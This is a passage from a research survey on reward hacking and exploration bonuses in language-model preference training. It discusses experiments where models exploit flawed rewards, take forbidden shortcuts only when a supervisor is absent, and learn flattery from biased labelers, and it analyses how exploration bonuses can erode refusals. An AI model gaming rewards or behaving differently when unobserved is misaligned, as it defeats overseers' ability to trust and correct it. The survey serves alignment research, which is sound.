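Other experiments suggest that finding the first hack is often the bottleneck. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that a model with three billion parameters learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. A version with seven billion parameters did so only after fine-tuning on examples of hacking, but then hacked in about 96 percent of cases. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), AI agents played series of text games while remembering earlier games. Three of the five models hacked. They often needed several games to discover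 a hack, but after using it once they almost always used it again. No training took place, so this result concerns exploration within a single context.

### Does less exploration prevent hacking?

If exploration causes reward hacking, reducing it should help. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated regulations in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real sets of rules, removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to score well under the remaining rules. The model's strategies matched the loopholes behind 61 percent of the removed amendments, even though it had no instructions to look for loopholes.

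Liu, Mou and colleagues tried several defenses in three of these environments, where the share was 70 percent. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.3, which makes a model choose its most probable words more often, worked best and reduced the share to 57 percent. A KL penalty and entropy regularization, a term that controls how random the model's choices are, made little difference.

However, sampling the same number of strategies from the untrained model found 54 percent of these loopholes across the 32 environments, so they were not especially rare. Less exploration can't prevent a model from finding loopholes that its samples already exploit often. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a bonus helps a model find loopholes that ordinary sampling would miss.

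### Can more exploration be a cure?

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in small grid worlds. The agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted. In one world, a short path to the goal crosses a square that the agent should avoid, but crossing it lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. All the models learned to use this shortcut. At 14 billion parameters, the observed reward reached about 40 and the hidden reward about 25.

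Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to a lack of exploration, because the models settled on the shortcut before trying the safe path. Yet a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the models from settling on the shortcut. An entropy bonus, which rewards more random word choices, made almost no difference at a weight of 0.01 and made the models incoherent at 0.1.

The design of the rewards is a simpler explanation. When no supervisor is present, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe path, so a model that explored both would still have a reason to choose the shortcut. In a second world, the agent should complete laps of a track but can also earn reward by moving back and forth over one square. The trained models moved back and forth and earned an observed reward of about 22. A much larger, untrained model that completed laps earned about 24, so even a model that discovered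 laps would have had little incentive to switch. Exploration can't correct the problem in either world because the fault is in the source of the reward, as it is with labeler error.

Exploration can help when the reward ranks honest work above the hack. *SAGE* (2025) describes agents that are meant to rewrite search queries but get stuck returning the original, which already scores fairly well. It proposes penalizing copying and prompting the agent to try other rewrites. This can work because a good rewrite finds better documents and so scores higher than a copy. The penalty also targets a known hack, whereas an optimism bonus does not distinguish hacks from other high-scoring responses.

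### When the model exploits the bonus

An exploration bonus is part of the training objective, so a model can learn to increase it at the expense of quality. *CDE* (2025) rewards a reasoning model for responses to which the model assigns low probability, and warns that this could favor improbable, inaccurate text. It therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the original reward and reduces it over time. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems, different answers are much easier to produce than correct ones. It limits the diversity reward and gives it only to correct answers. This safeguard depends on the checker, because if the checker accepts wrong answers, the bonus rewards the model for finding different ways to fool it.

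*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested the effect of rewarding novelty at more tokens. Its method normally rewards novelty only where the model chooses something other than its most probable next token, which is about 20 percent of tokens. On a summarization task, extending the reward to every token left diversity about the same and reduced the reward model's quality score from 0.95 to 0.88. This is direct evidence that too much novelty reward can lower quality, but not that novelty rewards increase hacking of the preference reward, since such hacking would have raised the reward model's score.

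The bonuses in VPO and XPO have a similar weakness, because a model can keep raising the bonus by making familiar responses less likely, without finding anything better. A small weight on the bonus, or a bounded bonus like that of Chen and colleagues, limits this incentive.

### Turning a curiosity signal into a penalty

A novelty signal can also be used for pessimism. Some curiosity methods train a small network to predict the output of a fixed one, and reward an agent for reaching situations where the prediction is poor, which suggests they are new. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead subtract such a signal from the reward. They apply this to *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. Selection involves no training, but a larger N optimizes more strongly against the reward model, because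 it gives unusual responses more chances to get the highest score.

Yu and colleagues trained a small network P to reproduce the reward model's internal representation T of typical responses. They then ranked candidates by

r̂(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where λ sets the degree of caution. They tested the method on a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters and up to 512 responses per problem, and counted an answer as good only if it was correct. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain math problems, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the highest accuracy for any N and the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

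| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Caution greatly reduced the losses from a large N, but on the two harder tests the best rule was to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical response. Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on responses to GSM8K problems, so its measure of typicality transferred to other tasks. The results also show that the reward model was poor on those tasks.

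In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 candidates, and caution moved it down to 996th. The solution contained a reasoning mistake, but it also ignored the required format for the final answer. Yu and colleagues think the format probably made it look unfamiliar to the network. If so, a wrong solution in the usual format might have stayed near the top.

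The network also must not be too accurate. Larger networks reproduced the reward model's representation more accurately but were worse at selecting responses, because they also predicted unfamiliar responses well. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on ordinary best-of-N, but only in a simplified setting with linear rewards and strong assumptions.

Yu and colleagues describe an earlier method by Huang, Block and others (2025) that applies pessimism to the selection as a whole. It keeps the distribution of selected responses close to the original model's in chi-squared divergence, the measure that χPO adds to DPO. This prevents performance from declining as N grows, but in most cases the method struggled to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is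 likely to misjudge them.

### Why confident errors get through

Another way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons. A pessimistic method lowers the score where their scores differ. This can catch estimation errors, because reward models with few relevant labels tend to extrapolate differently. But when the labeler is consistently wrong, the reward models learn the same wrong score.

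The flawed response with a labeler score of 2 shows how the protection disappears. Assume that the scores of ordinary responses are known exactly and that the ensemble's spread s matches the statistical uncertainty about the flawed response. After n comparisons with ordinary responses, s² is roughly 1/(0.197n). The worst-case formula of Hahami and colleagues subtracts s²/(2β) from the score. At β = 0.1, this gives:

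| Comparisons of the flawed response | Spread s | Pessimistic score | Share of the optimal policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | −0.54 | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.32 | 1.49 | 12% |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1.87 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 1.97 | 94% |

With few labels, pessimism keeps the flawed response out because its reward is uncertain, and it would also keep out an excellent response with the same labels. With enough labels, the policy is almost the same as without pessimism. A pessimistic learner may never collect enough labels to reach the lower rows, because it avoids the response. An exploration bonus leads the learner to collect those labels.

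When the labeler overrates a common kind of response, the learner can find the flaw without optimism, and pessimism does little to prevent its exploitation. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 20 percent of its responses, and the labeler scores these half a point above the others although they are worth half a point less. Two hundred ordinary draws contain about 40 flattering responses, so the learner needs no bonus to find them. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy flatters the user 97 percent of the time. A caution network trained on typical responses would not flag flattery as unfamiliar, and the models in an ensemble trained on the labeler's verdicts would all score it highly. Distance from the reference model is also a weak warning sign, because flattery can become at most five times as common.

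Developers need information from a source other than the same labeler to detect such an error. Judges from different model families may help, since *Judging the Judges* found length biases in opposite directions, but they would still miss errors they all share. Expert review or a hard check, such as running a program on hidden tests, can reveal those shared errors.

Fixing the source of reward hacking can work well. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, reduced the rate at which AI agents exploited their tasks from 6.5 to 0.8 percent by making the task environments harder to manipulate. In the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, one judge accepted each worthless pattern on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and no model trained against that judge learned to exploit it. Partial fixes were less effective. When Lyu and colleagues blocked a single pattern for weaker judges, the model exploited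 another one in all four runs. Two of these runs blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first in the original run, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

Lyu and colleagues recommend measuring exposure before training to find the flaw that a model is most likely to exploit first. That measurement could miss flaws that an exploration bonus later makes more common, so developers who use a bonus would have to repeat the measurement on the model's responses during training.

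## Do exploration bonuses pull a model away from safe behavior, and can that be prevented?

An exploration bonus can pull a model away from safe behavior because it lowers the probability of the reference model's usual responses, and a safety-trained reference model usually refuses harmful requests. The pull was probably slight at the bonus weights used in the XPO experiments, but the main experiments on VPO, XPO, SELM and GEB didn't measure refusals. Developers could limit the pull by exploring with one model and releasing another. Some versions of this have improved chat quality, but their effect on safety is unknown.

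### A prompt with two responses

In a simple example, a harmful request has only two possible responses, refusing and complying. The reference model refuses with probability 0.95, and the model in training refuses with probability p. For every reference response ỹ in the data, XPO adds α log π(ỹ|x) to the loss. If ỹ is a refusal, the term is α log p, and minimizing it lowers p. If ỹ is a compliant answer, the term is α log(1 − p), and minimizing it raises p.

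Refusals are 19 times as common in the data, but each compliant answer pushes 19 times as hard, so the two effects cancel on average at p = 0.95. This balance is unstable because the net push on the log-odds of refusal always points away from the reference model, with a size proportional to α|p − 0.95|. Once p drops a little, perhaps because training on other prompts has changed the network's shared weights, the bonus pushes it down further.

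Without a comparison between refusing and complying, nothing in the loss stops p, the probability of refusing, from falling. Comparing a refusal with itself is uninformative, and α log p decreases without limit as p approaches zero. In online training, the next batch would then contain compliant answers, which a labeler who prefers refusals could reject, but only after the model had produced them.

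Comparisons that refusal has won do resist the fall. Let u be the change in the log-odds of refusal since the start of training. Each such comparison contributes log(1 + e^(−βu)) to the loss, which rises by at most β for each unit that u falls. Each refusal in the bonus lowers the loss by at most α per unit. Both rates approach their maximum as refusals become rare, so the loss has a lower limit only if

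α × (refusals in the bonus) < β × (comparisons that refusal won against compliance).

With one such comparison for every refusal in the bonus, this means α < β. That condition keeps the loss from decreasing without bound but does not fully protect refusals. The table shows the results of gradient descent on this loss at β = 0.1.

| α | Refusals decline if they start below | Where the decline ends |
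|---|---|---|
| 0.5β | never | – |
| 0.9β | 35% | about 5 in a billion |
| 2β | 73% | no limit |
| 20β | 98% | no limit |

At α = 0.9β, a model that still refuses half the time recovers, but one that refuses a quarter of the time stops refusing almost entirely. A model can recover from any starting point only if α is below about 0.67β.

Real data would contain far fewer useful comparisons. Suppose XPO starts with 1,000 harmful prompts like this one and, for each, draws one response from the current model and one from the reference model. About 902 pairs consist of two refusals, 95 contain one refusal and one compliant answer, and two or three contain two compliant answers. The bonus includes about 950 refusals, and refusal can win at most 95 comparisons against compliance, so α has to be below 0.1β. A model that refuses more reliably at the start produces fewer comparisons that can protect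 its refusals, so the limit falls to 0.002β for a model that refuses 99.9 percent of the time.

### How large is α in practice?

The theorem of Xie and colleagues sets

α = c · β/[(B + R)e^(2R)] · √(log(|Π|T/δ)/(T · C_cov)),

where c is an unspecified constant and the other symbols are those of the XPO bound. Whenever the theorem's guarantee is meaningful, this α is far below β. For R = B = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, with constants set to 1, a bound on the loss below one point implies that α is less than β/2,000.

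In the first round of their experiment, α was 0.0001β. By the counting argument above, this would be too large only if the model complied with fewer than about one in 10,000 harmful requests. They also clipped log(π/π_ref) inside the bonus to between −500 and 500, which keeps the loss finite. But the limit takes effect only when a response has become e^500 times rarer than under the reference model, long after refusals have disappeared.

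The theorem guarantees little about refusals, because it bounds a loss averaged over all prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful and the model loses a full point on each, the average loss rises by only 0.001.

VPO's α is on a different scale from XPO's. Mei and colleagues multiply it by β, and their bonus is an average over calibration responses, while the DPO part of the loss is a sum over comparisons. In their theorem, α can grow as √T, but the number of comparisons grows as T, so the bonus has less influence as labels accumulate. In XPO's loss, both parts are sums that grow at the same rate.

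The shape of the bonus also matters. One version of GEB rewards the average of 1/π(y). As the log-odds of a refusal fall, its 1/π(y) grows exponentially, while the comparison loss opposing that fall grows only linearly. In principle, the total loss therefore has no lower limit, however small the bonus's positive weight. The version that rewards −π(y) can lower the loss by at most its own weight. Li and colleagues found that performance was stable when the bonus was between a millionth and a hundredth of the size of the main loss, but little can be inferred from a ratio measured at ordinary probabilities about how large the 1/π(y) bonus becomes at low ones.

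An explicit KL penalty on the harmful prompts would help near the reference model but not far from it. XPO's bonus rewards KL(π_ref ‖ π), while the usual penalty is on KL(π ‖ π_ref). For small changes the two are nearly equal, so a penalty with weight β outweighs a bonus with weight α if α < β. For a model that never refuses, however, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is log 20, or 3.0, so the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.3 points, while the bonus is infinite because KL(π_ref ‖ π) is infinite.

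The example exaggerates the danger by allowing only one alternative to the refusal. A real model can word a refusal in thousands of ways, and lowering the probability of one may raise the probability of another. Whether the probability moves to another refusal or to a harmful answer depends on how the network generalizes, which only an experiment can show.

### Missing safety evaluations

Xie and colleagues note that the choice of β is important for safety and reliability. Their eleven benchmarks cover chat quality, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, but none tests whether the model refuses harmful requests. The closest is TruthfulQA, on which XPO scored slightly below iterative DPO. Both improved on the starting model by more than six points, so the result doesn't suggest that XPO damaged truthfulness.

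The main experiments on the other three methods have the same gap. Zhang and colleagues found that SELM scored within 0.1 points of iterative DPO on TruthfulQA after three rounds. A model could score well on any of these benchmarks even if its refusals had changed a lot, because the prompts are mostly harmless.

A useful evaluation would report the refusal rate on harmful requests after each round, with and without the bonus and at several values of α. It would also report the refusal rate on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would pass the first test. Some of the harmful requests would try to trick the model into complying. Checking the responses the model writes during data collection for safety would show whether exploration itself is unsafe, even if the final model is safe.

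### DPO can lower refusals without a bonus

Training can also weaken refusals when there is no bonus at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that DPO tends to lower the probability of the reference model's responses. For any policy other than π_ref,

E_ref[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π) < 0.

On average, the reference model's responses lose log-probability whenever training changes the model. *Self-Exploring Language Models* argues that DPO favors unfamiliar responses indiscriminately and that SELM's bonus makes this preference more selective. After one round, the SELM model gave higher implicit rewards than the DPO model to both the preferred and the rejected held-out responses, so the bonus did not make all ordinary text less likely than DPO did. But those responses came from a public dataset, not from the reference model, so the result doesn't show what happened to the reference model's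 refusals.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that this kind of movement can seriously damage safety. The paper uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a fall in the probability of preferred responses during preference training. In a simple case, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". When the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

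They trace the effect to pairs of responses with similar internal representations. An update that lowers the probability of the losing refusal also lowers that of the winning one, and the lost probability can shift to responses with the opposite meaning. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar representations, as measured by a score they developed, largely prevented the damage.

This result matters for deciding which responses should receive a bonus. GEB gives its bonus only to rejected responses, to keep preferred ones from becoming less likely. When a refusal is preferred to a compliant answer, this restriction helps, because the bonus makes the compliant answer less likely. When one refusal is preferred to another, the bonus makes the rejected refusal less likely, which is the change that caused displacement in the experiments of Razin and colleagues. In the example with 1,000 harmful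 prompts, about 90 percent of the comparisons are between two refusals.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much a model forgets when it learns a new task through supervised fine-tuning or online reinforcement learning. It finds that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities much better at similar performance on the new task. Under both methods, the amount of forgetting is predicted by the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that online learning causes less forgetting because it reinforces responses the model already gives, so among the many policies that solve a task, it tends to reach one close to the starting model.

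An exploration bonus works against that tendency. Shenfeld and colleagues measure the divergence as KL(π_ref ‖ π), which XPO's bonus rewards, apart from a constant. If the relationship they found between divergence and forgetting also holds for training with a bonus, a stronger bonus should cause more forgetting for the same gain on the task. But they measured general abilities, not refusals, and did not train with a bonus. A bonus as small as XPO's may also change the divergence very little compared with DPO itself.

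### When the reference model is a poor guide

Even a strict KL limit can fail to prevent unwanted behavior. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that learned by imitating a trusted person. The model assigns little probability to actions the person would avoid, but only in familiar situations. In an unfamiliar one it has no relevant examples, so it must assign some probability to many simple patterns of behavior, including ones the person would never follow.

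Suppose the trusted person would take a harmful action with probability 0.01 at each step. A policy that takes it 100 times in a row has a KL divergence of 460 from the person's policy, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is 46 points. But suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the person always takes that action in situations like this. The same policy then has a KL divergence of at most 13.8 from the imitator, and the penalty is at most 1.4 points. The same limit holds even for 10,000 steps, because each repetition raises the probability the imitator assigns to the hypothesis, so further repetitions add almost nothing to the penalty.

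Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealized Bayesian imitator. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem plausibly matters in practice, though they consider current systems too weak to show the full failure. This matters for exploration because a bonus favors responses the reference model rarely gives, and in long conversations and tasks, such responses lead to unfamiliar situations, where the KL penalty is least reliable.

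The proposed remedy applies pessimism to the reference model. The imitator should give each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it, and use the remaining probability to ask for help. The proposal is theoretical, and no one knows how to compute it for a large language model.

### Training with a moving reference or none

SELM changes the reference model for the KL penalty after every round. If the estimated rewards stay the same, each round multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β) before rescaling, so three rounds have the same effect as one round at a third of β.

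Suppose the labeler prefers compliance on the harmful prompt by only 0.1 points. At β = 0.1 and with a fixed reference model, the optimal policy refuses 87 percent of the time, down from 95 percent. With a new reference model each round, the rate falls to 49 percent after three rounds. Xiong and colleagues, who keep the original reference model throughout, observe that replacing it each round resembles optimizing the reward without a KL penalty.

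Several recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty. These models learn from problems whose answers a program can check. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removes the penalty because a model that learns long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. It also loosens the limit on how fast improbable tokens can become more likely, which helps maintain exploration. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recipe that omits the penalty and adds an entropy bonus, whose weight adapts to keep the model's choices sufficiently random.

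In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) warn that common exploration incentives, such as entropy regularization and count-based bonuses, need careful tuning against the task reward. Their own method instead rewards the best of several attempts at a problem. It keeps a KL penalty, so better exploration doesn't require removing it.

*LAD* (Li and Li, 2026) trains a model to match a target distribution rather than to maximize the average reward. The target is π_old(y|x) · exp(A(x, y)/η), normalized to sum to 1, where π_old is the policy that generated the current responses, A is how much better a response did than average, and η controls how far the target differs from π_old. This preserves several good solutions where ordinary training would settle on one, and it needs no separate entropy bonus. But π_old is updated during training,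 so nothing in the loss pulls the model back to its original behavior.

Li and Li evaluated their method on mathematics and code, where reliable checkers make a KL penalty less necessary as a guard against reward errors. But these checkers don't test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The findings on forgetting suggest that a model trained online without a KL penalty may remain fairly close to the starting model. It is unclear how far this holds with a strong entropy or novelty bonus.

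### Exploring with one model and releasing another

A bonus is useful because it improves the data, and the model that collects the data doesn't have to be the one users talk to. Xiong and colleagues separate these roles in their online algorithm. A *main agent* maximizes the reward that best fits the comparisons, with a KL penalty toward the original reference model. A second policy, the *enhancer*, is chosen to produce responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to the main agent's, while staying within a set distance of the main agent. The labeler compares the two policies' responses, and both policies are updated using the results, but only the main agent is a candidate for release.

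Finding the best enhancer is impractical for a language model, so the practical version uses variants of the main agent, such as the same model sampled at a different temperature. Starting from a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model, it reached 34.79 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0. This shows that a method based on the split can produce a good chat model, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the split or show that the main agent stayed safer than a single exploring model would have.

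XPO's experiment used a simpler kind of separation, in which the final round trained on data from optimistic models but had no bonus. When developers choose the best model from all rounds, they could also test refusals with little extra work and reject any model whose refusal rate had dropped.

A fuller separation would use an optimistic loss to collect data and then a pessimistic loss to train the released model, starting from the original reference model. VPO provides both losses, but Mei and colleagues tested them separately, and no published study seems to have combined them this way.

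The two-response example shows why the combination is promising. If π_cal is the reference model, the pessimistic term is lowest at p = 0.95, the reference model's refusal rate, so the term restores that rate on a prompt without informative comparisons. This point was unstable under the exploration bonus, and reversing the sign makes it stable.

The pessimistic term also limits the damage from a mislabeled comparison. Suppose the data contain 20 reference responses to harmful prompts, 19 of them refusals, and one comparison in which a compliant answer was mistakenly marked as the winner. Plain DPO, trained until its loss stops falling, would drive the refusal rate toward zero. If the pessimistic term gives each of the 20 responses a weight of β, the released model still refuses about 93 percent of the time.

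This approach requires a second training run, and the final model may reject excellent but unusual responses that have only a few labels. The offline theorems also have to be applied carefully, because the simplest guarantees assume independent comparisons between responses from a fixed source, while optimistic policies choose their data based on earlier labels. Pessimism does not protect against a labeler who consistently prefers a harmful answer.

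### Keeping safety prompts out of the bonus

Developers could also vary the sign of the added term by prompt. The term would be α Σ s(x) log π(ỹ|x), where s(x) is +1 for ordinary prompts, 0 for prompts on which the model should stop exploring, and −1 for prompts on which it should stay close to the reference model. Harmful requests would get 0 or −1, and their comparisons would remain in the DPO part of the loss.

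Setting s(x) to zero stops the bonus from directly discouraging refusals, but a bonus on ordinary prompts can still make the model less likely to begin an answer with "I can't help with that", because the model uses the same weights for all prompts. A value of −1 counteracts this if the training data include enough harmful prompts of the right kinds. It would also preserve the reference model's mistakes on those prompts, such as refusing a harmless question about medication because it resembles a dangerous one.

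The method depends on a classifier that recognizes safety-relevant prompts. Requests it misses would receive the ordinary bonus, and these are probably also the requests the model refuses least reliably on its own. The VPO, XPO, SELM and GEB experiments did not test this safeguard. GEB's restriction selects responses by whether they won or lost, so it treats a losing refusal like any other losing response. Combining GEB's restriction with the filter of Razin and colleagues would at least remove many comparisons between two similar refusals, but they tested the filter only with ordinary preference training.

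### Trial text and trial actions

These safeguards all protect the final model, but exploration can also cause harm during training, depending on what the model does in each trial. When a chat model writes a harmful answer that only a labeler reads, the direct damage is usually small. The text may distress a human labeler, and a record of dangerous instructions needs secure storage, but the developer can delete the answer and use the labeler's rating to make similar answers less likely.

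A model that uses tools can do harm before anyone scores its actions. It may send a message, delete a file or enter another organization's computer system, and a low score afterward doesn't undo the action. If a bonus leads an agent to try 200 unfamiliar actions, each with a 1 percent chance of causing serious damage, the chance of at least one damaging action is 87 percent. If a reviewer checks every action beforehand and blocks 95 percent of the damaging ones, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

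The usual regret bounds for exploration assume rewards within a fixed range, so the worst possible trial loses a limited number of points, and later successes can make up for it. That assumption is reasonable for a bad summary but not for the loss of a hospital's records. XPO's guarantee also doesn't cover actions with unpredictable results, such as those that depend on a website or another person.

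For agents, optimism is therefore safest in a simulated or isolated environment, or when the labeler judges a written plan before the agent carries it out. In both cases, a trial has little more direct effect on the outside world than generating text does. When actions have irreversible effects, pessimism is appropriate even during data collection, because the information from an unsafe trial may not justify the harm.
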